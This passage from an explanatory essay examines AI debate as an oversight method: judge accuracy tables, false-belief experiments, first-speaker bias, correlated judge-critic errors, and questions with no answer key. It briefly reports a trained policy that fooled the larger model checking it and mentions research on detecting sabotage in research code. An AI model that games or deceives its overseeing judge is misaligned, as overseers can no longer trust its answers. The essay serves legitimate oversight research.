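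People remained poor judges of these questions even after a debate, but their combined verdicts were more accurate than their individual ones. When the researchers put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Live discussion added nothing, since accuracy in the 127-person group was 62.2% afterwards. Participants who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, but they supplied only 28% of the verdicts.

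Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, has said he hopes for more experiments with human participants. He considers past oversight experiments too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. Three 100-word speeches about a fact are unlikely to contain such an argument.

### How much the starting point explains

On the same pairs of statements, GPT-5.2 gained about six points from debate and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .068). But these models began with twice the accuracy of the main human group, so they had fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to lose. The published percentages make it possible to separate the two kinds of change:

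| Judge | Right before the debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, main group | 41% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, all three groups | 48% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
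| GPT-4o | 86% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Claude abandoned about one correct answer in ten, the same rate as people in the main group. This hurt Claude's accuracy far more because it started with so many correct answers. If people had started at 85% and switched at the main group's rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%. At the rates for all three groups, it would have fallen to 77%, slightly below Claude's result. This calculation probably underestimates people's accuracy, since someone who knows more about a subject should be harder to talk out of a correct answer. Still, much of the contrast between people and Claude could come from the difference in their starting accuracy.

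GPT-5.2 and Claude started almost level and read the same debates, but Claude was almost nine times as likely to give up a correct answer, so the starting point can't explain the differences between models. On this evidence, the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice between a person and a model.

### Giving models false beliefs

Carro and colleagues anticipated the problem and also ran the experiment with models that started near 50%. They did this by writing a general belief into each judge's instructions, true in half of the runs and false in the other half. The people in the last row held their beliefs already:

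| Judge | With the true general belief | With the false general belief | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
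| People, main group | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Even from a similar starting point, some models benefited from debate more than others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 and 10 points. Both gains were significant and close to the ten-point estimate for people. The other three models barely changed.

The false beliefs may not have worked like real ones, though. Each judge had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions can conflict. A model that keeps giving the wrong answer might be unpersuaded, or it might be staying in character. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that role-playing played a part. It corrected 43% of its mistakes when it had no assigned belief, but became less accurate after reading debates on the same statements when it was assigned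 a false one. The models also followed their assigned beliefs more closely than people followed their own. Before the debate, the models' specific answers matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

The researchers also tried a different method on three small open models, adjusting their internal activity to keep them close to a chosen persona, such as a physicist or someone with a fear of flying. Debate didn't significantly improve these judges under any method. Much of their failure comes from a simpler flaw, a bias toward the argument presented first. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude didn't show this bias. A developer can detect it by running each debate in both orders, but averaging the two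 verdicts won't make such a judge useful, because a judge that always favors the first speaker is right exactly half the time.

### Who should judge

Carro and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on fully automated training. That doubt is justified for some judges, but the results don't support replacing them with people. Claude was right 79% of the time even after its decline, compared with 58% for the main human group. A judge's improvement after a debate shows whether the debate helped, but final accuracy matters more to a developer choosing who should set the reward. The best models were well ahead on these topics, probably because the facts were in their training data. The experiment can't show who would judge better on a question that is new to everyone.

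*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had people judge 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants held sceptical views about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources debated each claim, and participants could question them. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics and people with mainstream views each gained about seven points from debate. After debate, an ordinary model judge reached 69.8%, about the same as people, and models with human-like personas and beliefs reached 78.5%. Personas seemed to help here, whereas assigned beliefs mostly made models worse in the later study. Carro and colleagues suggest that the assigned beliefs in the two experiments may have overridden the models' own knowledge to different degrees.

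These figures are a problem for the plan to tune judges on human verdicts. A model that perfectly imitated the people in Carro and colleagues' main group would be right 58% of the time, and tuning GPT-5.2 to match them would make it a worse judge. The plan makes more sense for questions that people can judge well, or for questions about what people want, where their verdicts are the standard. A developer could rely on the model's own knowledge for factual disputes and use human verdicts to teach it which flaws matter.

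### Mistakes that the judge and critic share

A critic can't expose a mistake that it also makes. In the earlier example where the judge and critic each missed 20% of wrong answers, 4% got past both if their mistakes were independent and 20% if they were identical. For cases in between, let j and c be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses:

share missed by both = j × c + ρ × √[ j(1 − j) × c(1 − c) ]

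If both rates are 20% and the correlation is 0.39, which Kohli measured across nine judges labelling sentence pairs, the result is about 10%. The critic would then catch half of the wrong answers that the judge would accept alone, while an independent critic would catch four fifths. The correlation in a real debate could be higher or lower than in Kohli's task, but the formula shows that even a moderate correlation substantially reduces the share of these errors that the critic catches.

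Choosing a better critic may not reduce the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. This measure excludes cases where two accurate models agree because both are right. Errors were substantially more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. As models improve, they seem to be converging on the same mistakes. Part of this may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and accurate models might reasonably prefer those.

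Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that one specialised scoring model made, and more expensive models from each vendor repeated them just as often. Passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. Because the errors were departures from human grades, a panel of models could have agreed almost unanimously and still disagreed with people. Human auditors are useful partly because their mistakes, though plentiful, are probably different from the models' mistakes.

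A developer can look for a critic from a different model family than the judge, and Carro and colleagues' results weakly support doing so. Their debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Of the five commercial judges, the only other Claude model, Sonnet 4, lost the most accuracy, while models from OpenAI and Google had the two largest gains. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to the debaters. But Elasky and colleagues found large gains with several judges from the critic's own family, so a critic can help a judge from the same family. Neither experiment changed the critic's family while keeping its accuracy the same, as a fair test requires.

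A judge model might also favour answers from its own family. If two related models make the same mistakes, one will tend to approve the other's wrong answers, which looks like favouritism even if the judge has no preference for the other's style. A style preference would do less harm in training, where all the competing answers come from one policy, because a fixed bonus for a familiar style would raise every score equally and leave the differences unchanged. It would matter more in a debate with a critic from another family, because the judge might side with the proposer for its familiar style. Bringing in such a critic to avoid shared mistakes could therefore introduce a new bias. Researchers could test for this by rewriting the same critique in each family's style and checking whether the verdict changes.

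### Questions with no answer key

Debate is most useful when no checker can mark the answer. Kenton and colleagues mention the quality of writing, matters of taste and open-ended research. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described wanting good feedback on long reports about public policy or scientific experiments, whose correctness people can't check themselves. Experiments have mostly used mathematics, code, puzzles and factual questions, because researchers need to know the right answers to measure whether the judge has improved.

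Carro and colleagues left out politically divisive questions because a debate might change a judge's mind without there being any independent way to tell whether the new view was better. They note that one earlier debate study used subjective questions and measured how persuasive the debaters were. They plan a separate study with other measures, such as bias and fairness.

The COVID-19 experiment comes closer, but its claims were controversial only among the public. Experts had checked each one against journal articles. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less effectively than surgical masks. By contrast, two people could agree on how many infections closing schools would prevent and how much teaching children would lose, and still disagree about whether to close them.

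A single model judge loses the most here. Human judges differ on how to weigh infections against lost teaching, so the policy has to write answers that a range of people would accept. One frozen judge applies much the same weighting every time. If it slightly undervalues teaching, training on half a million verdicts will push every answer toward undervaluing it too.

In the research note *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) have so far found that debate gives little or no improvement over a lone judge at spotting flaws in research code.

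For tasks with no answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. This would be cheap and easy to repeat. But accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, and Liu and colleagues' policy fooled the larger model that was supposed to check it. If debate and direct grading both produced answers that appealed to the stronger judge, both would count as successes, even if the answers were wrong.

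The audit of critics that Elasky and colleagues recommend poses a similar difficulty, because someone has to know which answers are good. For policy reports, that means paying specialists to study a small set closely and accepting that they will sometimes disagree.

Specialists could also compare the finished models. Researchers would train one policy by direct grading and another by debate, with the same judge and the same computing power, and give specialists pairs of answers without saying which policy wrote which. With 400 pairs, the researchers could estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often specialists prefer the debate policy's answer. At two hours a pair, that would take 800 hours, slightly less than auditing one in a hundred debates from the imagined training run. Persuasive writing might still mislead the specialists, so they would need time to check sources and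 calculations. Where they disagreed about values, the researchers could report how each group of specialists voted and see whether only those who already shared the judge's priorities preferred the debate policy's answers.
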